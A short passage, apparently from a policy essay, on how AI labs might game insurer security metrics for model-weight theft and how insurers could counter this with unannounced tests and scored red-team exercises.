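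Each of these measures becomes less reliable if labs learn to optimise for it. Trout cites critics who found insurers encouraging customers to do box-checking exercises or hide information to avoid liability. The savings on a premium are too small to make a frontier lab do much of this. In the running example, halving criminal theft lowers the criminals-only pure premium by only $650,000 a year. But if investors, customers or regulators began to rely on the published price, a lab might spend its security budget on whatever the insurer measured, even if it knew that an intelligence service would get in some other way.

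Insurers could make this harder by changing their tests without notice and by scoring results instead of counting controls. For example, they could record how long hired attackers took to reach a decoy weights file and whether anyone at the lab noticed. A lab could still prepare for the kind of attackers insurers usually hire, but it would have a much harder time preparing for an evaluator who works there all year and can ask the security staff what worries them most.
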